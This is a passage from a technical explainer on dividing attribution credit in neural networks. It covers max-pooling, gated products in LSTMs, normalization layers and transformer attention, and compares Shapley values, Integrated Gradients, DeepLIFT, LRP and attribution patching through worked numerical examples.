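For the 5, this gives 5/3 + 1/2 + 5/6 = 3. There is one term for each pair of inputs, so the running time grows with *n*², whereas Lundberg and Lee give *n* · 2ⁿ for the direct method. A pool of 50 inputs, like those in the network of Landecker and colleagues, has 1,225 pairs but more than 10¹⁵ subsets. The slice formula is faster still, because after sorting the inputs it needs only one pass from smallest to largest.

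### How the division compares with other rules

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only credits with three properties. The credits add up to the change in the output, and an absent input gets no credit. The third property, which they call consistency, is that an input's credit doesn't fall if the model changes so that the input's effect grows or stays the same, whatever the other inputs are.

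Winner-take-all violates consistency. In a pool of 4 and 4, switching on the second input raises the output by 4 if the first is off and by 0 if it is on, and the same is true in a pool of 5 and 4. Yet winner-take-all gives the second input a credit of 2 in the pool of 4 and 4, where it splits the tie equally, and 0 in the pool of 5 and 4. The input's Shapley value is 2 in both. Proportional sharing is also inconsistent, since it gives the second input 2 in the pool of 4 and 4 but 2.22 in the pool of 5 and 4.

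Slicing also limits the total credit that many weak inputs can receive. In a pool with a 5, a 4 and 397 inputs of 0.1, proportional sharing gives the weak inputs 82% of the credit. The Shapley division gives them about 2%, because they receive credit only from the slice between 0 and 0.1.

When a network builds the max of two non-negative inputs from ReLUs, deep Taylor LRP already divides credit as Shapley values do. The smaller input *b* gets *b*/2 and the larger input *a* gets *a* − *b*/2. This is why the method's credits did not jump when 5 and 4.99 swapped.

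### How 52 people divided five dollars

Lundberg and Lee also asked whether the Shapley division matches what people consider reasonable. They had 52 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, read a story about three men who earned money based on the highest score among them. The men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, so together they earned $5. Each participant divided the money among the three.

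A second story, with 30 participants, concerned a sickness score that was 5 if a patient had only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both and 0 with neither. For a patient with both symptoms, each symptom adds 5 if it comes first and subtracts 3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.

Lundberg and Lee compared the most common answer to each story with the credits from Shapley values, DeepLIFT (which works backward through a network) and LIME (which approximates the model near the input by a weighted sum). People's answers agreed much more closely with Shapley values than with the other two. For the three men, the Shapley division is $3, $2 and $0.

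This is some evidence that people find the division easy to accept, which matters because a heatmap is more useful if readers interpret its numbers as intended. But the participants were deciding how to pay people, and may have wanted to reward the second man for answering four questions. That reason doesn't apply to an activation of 4. We also can't tell from the most common answer how many participants preferred another division.

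One pool is also not enough to distinguish between rules that give similar numbers. The *p*-norm rule with *p* = 2 gives 3.05, 1.95 and 0, which anyone dividing five dollars would probably round to 3, 2 and 0. A pool of 5, 4 and 4 would be a better test. Shapley values give 2.33, 1.33 and 1.33, while the *p*-norm rule gives 2.19, 1.40 and 1.40, but the difference is still small.

Matching intuition also doesn't show that an explanation describes a network correctly. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, warn that a network may solve a task in a way people don't expect, for example by using an accidental correlation. They therefore consider it dangerous to judge explanations by how they look.

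Lundberg and Lee tested each method on a neural network by using it to choose 20% of the pixels to mask in images of a handwritten 8, so that the network would classify them as 3s. They measured the change in the network's scores over 20 images, and methods closer to Shapley values did better. They describe the network as two convolutional layers and two dense layers, without mentioning max-pooling, so this result isn't evidence about how to divide credit among the inputs to a max.

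### When the winner changes

With a reference of 0, changing an input to its actual value cannot lower the max. With other references, some inputs can raise the max while others lower it. Suppose a pool has reference values (0, 3) and actual values (5, 1). The max rises by 2, from 3 to 5, and the largest input changes from the second to the first.

If the first input switches on first, the output rises from 3 to 5, and switching on the second input then changes nothing. If the second input switches on first, the output falls from 3 to 1, and switching on the first input then raises it to 5. Averaged over the two orders, the first input's effect is (2 + 4)/2 = 3 and the second's is (0 − 2)/2 = −1.

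Integrated Gradients moves both inputs at once. After a fraction *t* of the way along the straight line from reference to actual values, the inputs are

$$(5t,\; 3-2t).$$

The second input is larger until *t* = 3/7, where 5*t* = 3 − 2*t*. Up to that point, the gradient is 1 for the second input and 0 for the first. The second input changes by −2 in total, so it receives −2 · 3/7 = −6/7. For the remaining 4/7 of the line, the gradient is 1 for the first input, which receives 5 · 4/7 = 20/7.

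| Method | First input (0 to 5) | Second input (3 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 3 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 20/7 ≈ 2.86 | −6/7 ≈ −0.86 |
| Whole change to the final winner | 2 | 0 |

All three divisions add up to 2. Crediting the whole change to the final winner hides the effect of the second input's fall, which would have lowered the output by 2 if the first input had stayed at 0. But a credit of −1 for the second input could mislead someone who wants to know what to change now, because putting that input back to 3 would leave the output at 5, so its removal effect is 0.

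### Integrated Gradients from a reference of zero

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients nearly agree in this example, but they differ greatly for the pool of 5, 4 and 0 with a reference of 0. The line from the reference to the actual values is (5*t*, 4*t*, 0), as *t* goes from 0 to 1. The first input is the largest at every point after the start, so its gradient is 1 and the others' gradients are 0. Integrated Gradients therefore gives credits of 5, 0 and 0, the same as winner-take-all. The two methods match for any reference in which all the inputs are equal, because the inputs then keep their final order along the whole line. As with winner-take-all, the credits jump when a 5 and a 4.99 trade places.

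The difference comes from how the two methods combine the inputs. Shapley values switch each input on completely, so the 4 is sometimes present without the 5. Integrated Gradients increases all the inputs together, so the 4 is never the larger input. Ancona and colleagues note that Integrated Gradients computes Aumann–Shapley values, a version of Shapley values for games with infinitely many players who each contribute almost nothing. They question how well this version suits a model with few inputs that each matter a lot, and a max pool is a good example.

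In a whole network, the straight line runs between two images, not between two sets of activations in a pool. The winner in a pool can therefore change along the way even if the reference image is black. Take two activations,

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(6x_1 - 1) \qquad \text{and} \qquad b = 4x_2,$$

where both network inputs go from 0 to 1. The activations end at 5 and 4, but *b* is ahead until the halfway point. The max rises from 0 to 2 while *b* is ahead and from 2 to 5 while *a* is ahead, so Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ a credit of 3 and $x_2$ a credit of 2. Here these are the Shapley credits of the pool, but only by coincidence. Without the constant −1, both activations would grow in proportion and $x_1$ would get everything.

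### DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP

Integrated Gradients needs many gradient calculations per explanation. DeepLIFT, the method introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, tries to account for the same kind of change in one backward pass. It runs the network on the input and the reference, and records how far every activation differs between the two. It then works backward with multipliers. An input's multiplier is its credit divided by its change:

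$$m_i = \frac{C_i}{x_i - r_i},$$

where $r_i$ is the reference value and $C_i$ the credit. Multipliers combine from layer to layer by a chain rule, as slopes do in the gradient calculation.

For a function with one input, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule sets the multiplier to the change in output divided by the change in input. If a ReLU's input goes from −1 to 3, its output goes from 0 to 3, so the multiplier is 3/4. At a max, this rule isn't enough. For the pool that goes from (0, 3) to (5, 1), the multipliers only have to satisfy

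$$5m_1 - 2m_2 = 2.$$

The two multipliers only have to satisfy one equation, so more than one pair works. Multipliers of 0.6 and 0.5 give the Shapley values, 4/7 and 3/7 give the Integrated Gradients attributions, and 0.4 and 0 assign the whole change to the input with the largest final value. Lundberg and Lee describe max-pooling as an open problem for DeepLIFT.

The earlier paper *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016) called DeepLIFT's rules for nonlinear parts intuitive but arbitrary. It proposed choosing the rules by calculating each part's Shapley values, and noted that this would give a different rule for the max. The 2017 paper developed this into Deep SHAP, which keeps DeepLIFT's chain rule but uses Shapley values as the credits in the multipliers. In the pool of 5, 4 and 0, the multipliers for the first two inputs are then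 3/5 and 2/4. The third input doesn't change, so it gets no credit whatever its multiplier is.

Software with SHAP in its name does not necessarily use this division. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) write in *ONNXExplainer* that the SHAP package explains neural networks with DeepLIFT. Ancona and colleagues left Deep SHAP out of their experiments because they consider it equivalent to DeepLIFT's Rescale rule when the reference is fixed at zero.

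Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch, also includes DeepLIFT. Its source code uses the Rescale rule for functions with one input. For max-pooling, it calls PyTorch's max-unpooling functions, which work like the unpooling step in deconvolution. A pool element that isn't the maximum for either the actual input or the reference should therefore get no credit, so the 4 in the pool of 5, 4 and 0 would get 0 instead of 2.

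Zhao and colleagues built a tool for the ONNX file format and asked people to compare its heatmaps with those from the SHAP package. For each of four image networks, participants judged the two equally good in at least 99.4% of cases. This shows that the tools behave alike, but not that either computes Shapley values. A user can find out which rule a library applies by having it explain a network consisting of a single max, with inputs of 5, 4 and 0 and a reference of 0. Credits of 3, 2 and 0 indicate the Shapley division, and 5, 0 and 0 indicate winner-take-all.

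### Maxima of complex numbers

Some networks for radar and magnetic resonance images compute with complex numbers, which have no natural order. Their max-pooling layers usually return the number with the largest magnitude. In a pool of 3 + 4*i* and 4, the magnitudes are 5 and 4, so the output is 3 + 4*i*. Eilers and Jiang (2024), in *DeepCSHAP*, adapt Deep SHAP to such networks and give a new algorithm for the max, because Max SHAP relies on ordering the inputs by value.

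The algorithm takes the actual and reference values and, at each position, finds whichever has the larger magnitude. It also finds the largest of the smaller magnitudes, which is the floor for the output whichever inputs are switched on. For each input, it then compares two sorted lists, one with the input's actual value and one with its reference value, using weights that depend only on the size of the pool. After sorting, the running time grows with *n*², as in Max SHAP.

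As printed, the algorithm can't be exact for every reference. If the actual values are 9, 10 and 8 and the reference values are all 0, the larger values are 9, 10 and 8 and the floor is 0. The larger values and the floor are the same if the actual values are 9, 10 and 0 and the reference values are 0, 0 and 8. The first input goes from 0 to 9 in both cases, so the algorithm must give it the same credit. But its Shapley value is 19/6 in the first case and 11/6 in the second, where the third input falls instead of rising. Eilers and Jiang report that the credits in their tests added up almost exactly to the change in the output, so their code may handle this case differently.

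The tests of DeepCSHAP used handwritten digits and radar images. In the radar test, the network received two image patches from different classes and had to identify both classes. An explanation of one class should give credit to the patch that shows it. DeepCSHAP did better than adaptations of four gradient-based methods in both tests. Those methods also assign credit differently in the rest of the network, so the results don't show how much DeepCSHAP's rule for the max contributed.

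### Either-or detection

For either-or tasks like those in multiple-instance learning, the ideal detector takes the max over parts of the image, scoring each part 1 if it contains the object and 0 if it doesn't. If the reference contains no object, the Shapley division gives each of the *k* parts with an object 1/*k* of the credit, so two identical dogs would get ½ each.

Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2022), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, use this structure to avoid trying every combination of pixels. Their method, h-Shap, divides the image into four quadrants and computes their exact Shapley values, which takes 2⁴ = 16 runs of the network. A quadrant with a value of 0 contains no object, so h-Shap discards it. It divides each remaining quadrant into four and repeats the process until the pieces reach a chosen minimum size. The remaining pieces all get equal credit.

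For an image of *n* pixels with *k* relevant pieces, the method needs at most

$$16\,k\,\log_4 n$$

runs of the network. A 1,024 × 1,024 image has 4¹⁰ pixels, so finding one relevant pixel would take at most 160 runs. Teneggi and colleagues prove that the credits are exact Shapley values if the detector really behaves as an either-or function of single pixels. With larger pieces, the credits are approximate.

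Real objects cover many pixels, so each piece has to be large enough for the network to recognize the object from it. On images of malaria-infected blood, the heatmap failed with pieces of 5 × 5 pixels because the network couldn't recognize a cell from such a small fragment. An object split between two quadrants can cause a similar problem. Teneggi and colleagues suggest shifting the grid and averaging the results.

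In tests on artificial images containing crosses, blood samples and street scenes with green traffic lights, h-Shap located the objects more accurately than the other Shapley-based methods and ran ten to a hundred times faster. Only Grad-CAM, a method based on gradients in a late layer, was faster, and it was less accurate. But the accuracy score measured only how well the heatmaps matched the known positions of the objects. A network that reacted to only one of six crosses would still satisfy the either-or task, and a heatmap showing all six would then get a good score while misdescribing the network.

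### The choice of reference

Every result in this approach depends on the reference. The table shows the Shapley values for the pool of 5, 4 and 0 when the reference has the same value at each position.

| Reference | Change in output | Credits for 5, 4 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 3, 2, 0 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 2 | 1.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |

The runner-up's share falls from 40% to 25% to zero. All three answers are correct because each divides a different change. Readers therefore need to know the reference to fully interpret a heatmap's numbers.

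A reference input of zero isn't always neutral. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares two equivalent models that differ only in how they encode gender. With this reference, being male gets a credit of 0 if male is coded as 0, and −10 if it is coded as 1. In images, a pixel that matches the reference can't get any credit, so a black reference hides the contribution of black pixels.

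Chen and colleagues prefer to calculate credits against many references drawn from real data, then average the credits. Averaging the references first can give a different result when the model takes a max. Suppose the references are (4, 0) and (0, 4). Each has a max of 4, but their average, (2, 2), has a max of 2. If the actual output is 5, the change to be credited is 1 from either reference but 3 from their average. In a linear model, averaging the references first would give the same credits.

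### Unrealistic mixtures

Computing Shapley values also requires running the network on inputs that mix actual and reference values. A photograph of a dog partly covered by a grey square may not resemble anything in the training data, so the network's output for that image may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary photographs.

Some of the mixtures may even be impossible inside a network. Neighbouring activations depend on many of the same pixels, so perhaps no image produces a 4 at one position and a 0 at the next. The Shapley division of the pool still uses the max with only the 4 present, which can be computed even though the network may never be able to produce those activations.

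One alternative is to fill in the missing inputs with values that are plausible given the ones present. As Chen and colleagues explain, this spreads credit among correlated inputs, including inputs the model doesn't use. In one example, body mass index received a lot of credit in a mortality model that didn't use it, because it was correlated with measurements the model did use. Unrealistic mixtures avoid this, so they are useful for finding out what a model computes. The plausible values are also hard to estimate, and Chen and colleagues know of no method designed to do this for deep networks.

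### Why local Shapley values do not add up to global ones

Deep SHAP calculates Shapley values at each node and chains them together. This satisfies conservation, but Ancona and colleagues point out that the chain rule doesn't hold for Shapley values in general. A network with one max and one ReLU is enough to show it:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\max(x_1,x_2) - 4\big).$$

Suppose the two inputs have actual values of 5 and 4 and reference values of 0. Moving both inputs from their reference values to their actual values raises the output from 0 to 1. Changing the second input from 0 to 4 never affects the output, which is 0 when the first input is 0 and 1 when the first input is 5. The network's Shapley values are therefore 1 for the first input and 0 for the second.

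Chaining the local Shapley values gives a different result. At the max, these values are 3 and 2. The max rises by 5 and the final output by 1, so the ReLU's multiplier is 1/5 and the credits are 0.6 and 0.4. The second input gets 40% of the credit even though it couldn't affect the output in any combination. Winner-take-all at the max, followed by the same multiplier, gives the correct credits of 1 and 0.

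Winner-take-all isn't better in general. If the network subtracts 3 instead of 4, the output rises by 2 and the network's Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5. The chain gives 1.2 and 0.8, while winner-take-all gives 2 and 0. The right division at the pool depends on what the rest of the network does with the max, and a rule that uses only the pool's inputs can't account for that.

One can instead compute Shapley values for the whole network, but Ancona and colleagues consider exact calculation feasible only up to about 20 to 25 inputs. For a digit classifier with 784 pixels and two max-pooling layers, they estimated the values by random sampling. This took 6 million runs of the network and about 4 hours for 50 images.

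They used these sampled Shapley values to test several faster methods, including their own, Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP). DASP considers many random sets of pixels at once by passing means and variances through the network in place of single activations. Its results were considerably closer to the sampled values than those of DeepLIFT or Integrated Gradients. The comparison confirms that fast backward methods can differ greatly from the network's Shapley values, but it doesn't show how much of the error arose at the max-pooling layers, because the networks also contained other nonlinear nodes.

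More accurate local calculations would not remove the problem. Chen and colleagues describe networks designed so that each node has only about two to four inputs, so its exact Shapley values take little computation. With a single hidden layer, the Shapley values for the whole network are also exact, but the network predicts less accurately. Using several layers improves the predictions but makes the network's Shapley values approximate again, because the method still combines the nodes' values layer by layer.

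## Products, normalization and attention

The output of a product, like that of a max, does not divide into a separate term for each input. Suppose a node multiplies a gate of 0.5 by a signal of 4 and outputs 2, where the gate is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the signal gets through. Setting either input to 0 would make the output 0. One can hold the gate fixed and credit the signal with the full 2, or divide the credit between the gate and the signal.

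### Dividing a product

The slope of the output is 4 with respect to the gate and 0.5 with respect to the signal, so gradient times input gives the gate 4 · 0.5 = 2 and the signal 0.5 · 4 = 2. These add up to 4, but the output is 2. The removal effects are also 2 and 2, because removing either input makes the product zero. Removal effects therefore add up to too much in a product, whereas in a max pool they add up to too little because one input can replace another.

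Shapley values with a reference of 0 give each input a credit of 1, because in either order, switching on the first input changes nothing and switching on the second raises the output by 2. Integrated Gradients also gives each input 1, because both slopes grow steadily from 0 along the path. Using only the slopes at the start of the path would give neither input any credit. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues use the product as an example of a function that a first-order approximation can't explain near zero, where the two inputs matter only jointly.

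If the gate is held at 0.5, the node computes 0.5 · *s*, which is an ordinary weighted sum with one term. The signal then gets a credit of 2 and the gate gets 0.

How far gradient times input misses the output depends on how the node responds to scaling. If multiplying every input by *t* multiplies the output by $t^d$, then

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = d\cdot f(x).$$

A max has a *d* of 1 because doubling its inputs doubles its output, so the credits add up to the output. For a product of two inputs, doubling both quadruples the output, so *d* is 2 and the credits add up to twice the output.

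A max can be written as a sum of signals multiplied by gates, as in max(5, 4, 0) = 1 · 5 + 0 · 4 + 0 · 0. Winner-take-all holds these gates fixed and credits the signals. Small changes in the inputs leave the gates at 1, 0 and 0, so holding them fixed doesn't alter the gradient. The gates in a product usually change with the input, so holding them fixed leaves that change out of the explanation.

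### Gates in recurrent networks

Gates are central to the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward. At step *t*, a memory cell computes

$$c_t = i_t\, z_t + f_t\, c_{t-1}.$$

The input gate $i_t$ controls how much of the new signal $z_t$ enters the memory, and the forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old memory remains. The network computes both gates from the current input and its earlier outputs.

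Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, extended LRP to gated recurrent networks with a rule that gives the signal all the credit and the gate none. They reason that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass, where it determined how much the product could contribute to later layers. The gate therefore still affects how much credit other inputs receive. If a forget gate stays at 0.9, for example, a contribution from 20 steps ago has shrunk to 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of its original size, and its credit shrinks with it.

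Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, justify the rule with deep Taylor decomposition, which compares the actual input with a nearby point where the output is 0. A gate comes from a sigmoid function, which never reaches 0, so the product can be 0 only if the signal is. The nearest such point therefore has the same gate value and a signal of 0. Only the signal differs between the two points, so it gets all the credit. The calculation is exact if the signal is linear or comes from a ReLU, but only approximate for the tanh function in standard LSTMs.

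They list four rules that satisfy conservation:

| Rule | Gate's share | Credits for gate 0.5 and signal 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal only | 0 | 0, 2 |
| Proportional | gate / (gate + signal) | 0.22, 1.78 |
| Proportional to absolute size | the same, without signs | 0.22, 1.78 |
| Equal | ½ | 1, 1 |

Negative numbers cause the same problem for proportional sharing here as in a max pool. With a gate of 0.5 and a signal of −0.4, the shares are 5 and −4. Proportional sharing also compares two numbers with no common scale, since a gate can't exceed 1 but a signal can be in any unit.

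### Evidence for crediting only the signal

Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, tested the rules on arithmetic, where the right credits are known. Their LSTMs read a sequence of numbers, two of them marked, and had to output the first marked number minus the second. In a good explanation, the credit for the first marked number should rise with its value, the credit for the second should fall with its value, and the rest of the sequence should get none. The table shows averages over 50 networks, each with a single memory cell.

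| Method | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share of credit on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 100% | −100% | 100% |
| LRP, signal only | 98.5% | −99.3% | 99.3% |
| LRP, equal | 7.7% | −28.9% | 42.3% |
| LRP, proportional | 3.1% | −8.4% | 15.0% |
| Gradient times input | 97.9% | −98.8% | 98.3% |
| Replacing each item with 0 | 99.0% | −69.0% | 25.4% |

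Gradient times input does well here even though it counts products twice, possibly because the gates were close to 0 or 1, where a sigmoid is almost flat and passes little gradient. Replacing items with 0 worked on a similar addition task but not on subtraction, probably because no training sequence had only one marked number.

The second test used an LSTM that sorts sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Arras, Osman and colleagues removed up to three words from each of 1,849 sentences, starting with those given the most credit, and measured how far accuracy fell on the sentences the network had classified correctly. They scaled the results so that random removal scores 0 and a ranking based on removing each word separately scores 100. The signal-only rule scored 97, gradient times input 66, proportional sharing 15 and equal sharing −3.

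These comparisons are stronger than any available for max-pooling, because the LRP versions differ essentially only in the rule for products. They show that crediting the gate can ruin an explanation. But the arithmetic test favours the signal-only rule in one respect, because the marked numbers enter these small networks as signals. The rule did worse in networks with more memory cells, and Arras and colleagues suspect that these larger networks also used gates to store the numbers.

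### When the information is in the gate

Arras and colleagues also describe a task where the rule misses something essential. An agent moves left and right along a line, collecting coins and a moneybag. Only coins collected after the moneybag count towards the reward, which the agent receives at the end. An LSTM learned to predict this reward from the record of the agent's moves.

The network stored whether the agent had the moneybag and used this to open the input gate for coins. Because the moneybag acted through a gate, the signal-only rule gave it no credit, even though the reward would be 0 if the agent never picked it up. Proportional and equal sharing both gave credit to the moneybag and to the moves that led to it, although some credit stayed inside the network instead of reaching an input.

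The heatmaps cover individual sequences, so they don't measure how often this happens, but they show that the best rule depends on what the network uses its gates for. In the film reviews, the words carried most of the information as signals, whereas here the prediction depended on a fact carried by a gate. *RUDDER* (2018), a method for tracing delayed rewards back to the actions that earned them, had already warned that a network may use gates that receive no credit.

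### Normalization

A normalization layer rescales activations to keep them in a useful range, often by dividing each one by a number computed from many of them. Raising one activation can therefore lower the outputs for the others.

Older image networks used local renormalization, in which neighbouring neurons suppress each other:

$$y_k = \frac{x_k}{\big(1 + b\sum_i x_i^2\big)^c}.$$

The simplest treatment is to ignore the layer and pass all the credit for $y_k$ to $x_k$. Treating the denominator as a constant gives the same result if credit is conserved, because $x_k$ is then the only input left.

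Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, also give credit to the neighbours. Their rule compares the actual input with one in which only neuron *k* is active, and uses the slopes at the actual input to approximate the neighbours' effect:

$$y_k \approx \frac{x_k}{(1+b\,x_k^2)^c} \;-\; 2bc\sum_{j\neq k}\frac{x_k\,x_j^2}{\big(1+b\sum_i x_i^2\big)^{c+1}}.$$

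If a neuron has value 2, its one neighbour has value 1, and *b* and *c* are both 1, the output is 2/6 = 0.33. The neuron's term is 2/5 = 0.40, and the neighbour's is −4/36 = −0.11. These add up to 0.29 instead of 0.33, so LRP divides the 0.33 in proportion to them, which gives the neuron a credit of 0.46 and the neighbour −0.13. The negative credit makes sense because removing the neighbour would raise the output to 0.40.

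Binder and colleagues tested this by replacing pixels with random colours, starting with those with the most credit. They measured the area under the curve of the classification score, where a lower area means the heatmap ranked the important pixels higher. On CIFAR-10, the Taylor-based rule lowered the area from 37.10 to 35.47 with one version of LRP and from 56.13 to 53.82 with another. On ImageNet and on MIT Places, a collection of scenes, the rule helped considerably with the two LRP settings that already worked best, but results with the other three were about the same or slightly worse. Crediting the neighbours seems worthwhile, but how much it helps depends on the rules used in the rest of the network.

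Batch normalization is easier to handle. After training, it usually applies fixed statistics, so it only multiplies by one constant and adds another. Samek, Arras and colleagues describe the standard solution of merging it with the neighbouring layer. A weight of 3 followed by division by 1.5 becomes a weight of 2, and LRP then handles an ordinary weighted sum. Holding these statistics fixed loses nothing, because they don't depend on the image.

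Layer normalization, which is common in language models and other transformers, subtracts the mean of each token's features and divides by their standard deviation. Features of 1 and 3 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so they become −1 and 1. Doubling the features to 2 and 6 gives −1 and 1 again. In the scaling formula, *d* is therefore 0, so the credits from gradient times input add up to 0 whatever the output is.

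Holding the statistics fixed gives usable credits, but the credits depend on which statistics are fixed. If both the mean and the standard deviation are fixed, the second output is (3 − 2)/1, so the 3 gets a credit of 3 and the remaining −2 belongs to a constant. If only the standard deviation is fixed, the mean is still a weighted sum of the features, so the 3 contributes 1.5 and the 1 contributes −0.5. Fixing only the standard deviation satisfies conservation, but neither version explains why the standard deviation was 1.

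### Attention weights as gates

Attention is the operation that moves information between tokens in a transformer. Each token has a value, which is the information it can pass on, and a key. The token that receives the information has a query. The network multiplies the query with each key to get a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights *A* that add up to 1. The output for token *t* is

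$$o_t = \sum_k A_{tk}\, v_k.$$

Each term is a gate times a signal. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) applies the signal-only rule with the attention weight as the gate and the value as the signal. It also proves that one can implement the rule by treating the gate as a constant and computing gradient times input.

Suppose two tokens have attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and values of 5 and 10. The output is 4 + 2 = 6, and if the weights are treated as fixed, the tokens get credits of 4 and 2. The first token gets more credit, but raising its attention score would shift weight from the 10 to the 5 and lower the output, at a rate of 0.8 · (5 − 6) = −0.8.

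Ordinary gradient times input includes this effect but violates conservation. If the scores are 1.39 and 0, which produce these weights, the credit that flows through the scores is −0.8 · 1.39 = −1.11. Each score is a product of the query and a key, so the query receives −1.11 and the keys together receive another −1.11. The total credit is then 6 − 2.22 = 3.78 instead of 6.

*Playing the Network Backward* compares two ways of dealing with this. In 2022, Ali and colleagues proposed holding the attention weights and layer normalization statistics fixed and passing credit only through the values. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, also passes credit through the softmax and the product of queries and keys.

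When attention weights are held fixed, an explanation covers what the model took from each token but not why it attended to that token. If a language model resolves "she" to Mary, the credit goes to the information from "Mary". The words that led the model to attend to "Mary" instead of another name may get nothing, just as the moneybag did. The same limitation applies to tracing circuits, the sets of components that produce a particular behaviour in a language model. Large-scale circuit tracing, such as that of Ameisen and colleagues in 2025, applies attribution to a model's internal features. If a trace holds attention fixed, explaining why the model attended where it did requires a separate analysis of the queries and keys.

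### Routing credit as a game

*Playing the Network Backward* treats backward rules as ways of choosing a route in a two-player game. In one version, the routing game, a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent, and a pixel's credit depends on how often routes end there on one player's turn compared with the other's. At attention layers, the players treat the attention weights from the forward pass as fixed and continue only through the values.

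A temperature τ controls how strongly players prefer the largest contributions. If input *i* contributes $a_i w_i$ to a weighted sum and all contributions are positive, a player moves to it with probability

$$\frac{(a_i w_i)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_k (a_k w_k)^{1/\tau}}.$$

These are the *p*-norm shares with *p* = 1/τ. At τ = 0.4, for example, contributions of 5 and 4 have probabilities of 64% and 36%. At τ = 1, the game exactly reproduces a family of LRP rules that treat positive and negative terms separately. Lower temperatures bring the rule for a weighted sum closer to winner-take-all, even though the sum's terms already provide a way to divide it.

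The main test used ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images by treating patches of 16 × 16 pixels as tokens. One metric, localization, measures the share of credit that falls inside the object's outline. Another, pixel flipping, removes the pixels with the most credit first and measures how high the network's score stays, so lower is better. The table gives results for 565 ImageNet photographs, with each tunable method tuned for the best localization on separate images.

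| Method | Credit inside the outline | Pixel flipping |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 |
| Routing game, τ = 1 | 0.509 | 6.97 |
| Routing game, tuned | 0.711 | 7.48 |

When the tuned game used full gradients through the attention layers instead of fixed weights, its localization score fell from 0.711 to 0.624. This direct comparison favours fixed weights for finding the object, but the settings had been chosen with fixed weights, which may exaggerate the difference. The game outscores AttnLRP only after tuning, and scores well below it otherwise.

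Pixel flipping favours AttnLRP, which does pass credit through the softmax, so different methods are best at outlining the object and at identifying the pixels the network needs. The tuned game uses τ = 0.4, which moves credit away from the terms of a weighted sum. This is a reasonable way to sharpen a heatmap, but the credits no longer divide the sum exactly, which was the appeal of using those terms as credits. Sharper routing can also remove background that the network used, as *Playing the Network Backward* acknowledges.

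The framework also offers a new version of the randomization test. Instead of comparing heatmaps, it compares the probabilities of all the routes, using the Hellinger distance

$$H = \sqrt{1 - \sum_{\zeta}\sqrt{\Pi_A(\zeta)\,\Pi_B(\zeta)}},$$

where $\Pi_A(\zeta)$ is the probability of route ζ in network *A*. The distance is 0 if the two networks use every route equally often and 1 if they share none. Suppose two routes lead to the same pixel, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 in one network and 0.2 and 0.8 in another. The heatmaps are identical, but the distance is √(1 − 0.8) = 0.45.

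Randomizing the weights from the output downwards changed the routes substantially from the first randomized layer on, and their distance from the original routes soon levelled off near its value for completely random networks. The heatmaps changed much less. On ViT-B/16, the untuned game's heatmaps still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals after every layer had been randomized, the highest of all the methods tested. The backward calculation therefore depends on the learned weights, but much of that dependence disappears when the routes are added up into a heatmap, which is what most users see.

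### Errors that arise downstream

Activation patching runs a language model on two similar inputs, replaces one component's activation in the first run with its activation from the second, and measures how the output changes. It doesn't use rules for individual nodes. The measured change is a removal effect with a realistic reference, since the replacement activation comes from an actual input, and it includes the effect of any change in attention in later layers. But patching needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching approximates all the effects from one backward pass by multiplying each component's gradient by the change in its activation.

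For a change δ in an activation *a*, the error of this approximation is

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) - \nabla M\cdot\delta \;=\; \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta + \text{smaller terms},$$

where *M* is the output score and *H* the matrix of its second derivatives, which describe how the slopes change. The product of 0.5 and 4 shows what the extra term does. If both inputs fall to 0, the gradient predicts a fall of 2 + 2 = 4. The second-order term adds 2 back, which leaves the correct fall of 2.

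Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters and concluded that most of this error comes from how later layers respond to the change. The curvature of the nonlinear function at the component itself had almost no correlation (0.04) with the curvature of the whole network's response, which was 2 to 66 times larger. Correcting the estimates with the local curvature alone produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

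Their correction computes the second-order term for the whole network and requires a second backward pass. A multi-step version divides the change into smaller steps and corrects each one. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names.

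| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% |

In Pythia-410M, the change was too large for a single step, which overshot and more than doubled the error. On the factual task, most of the error remained even after five steps.

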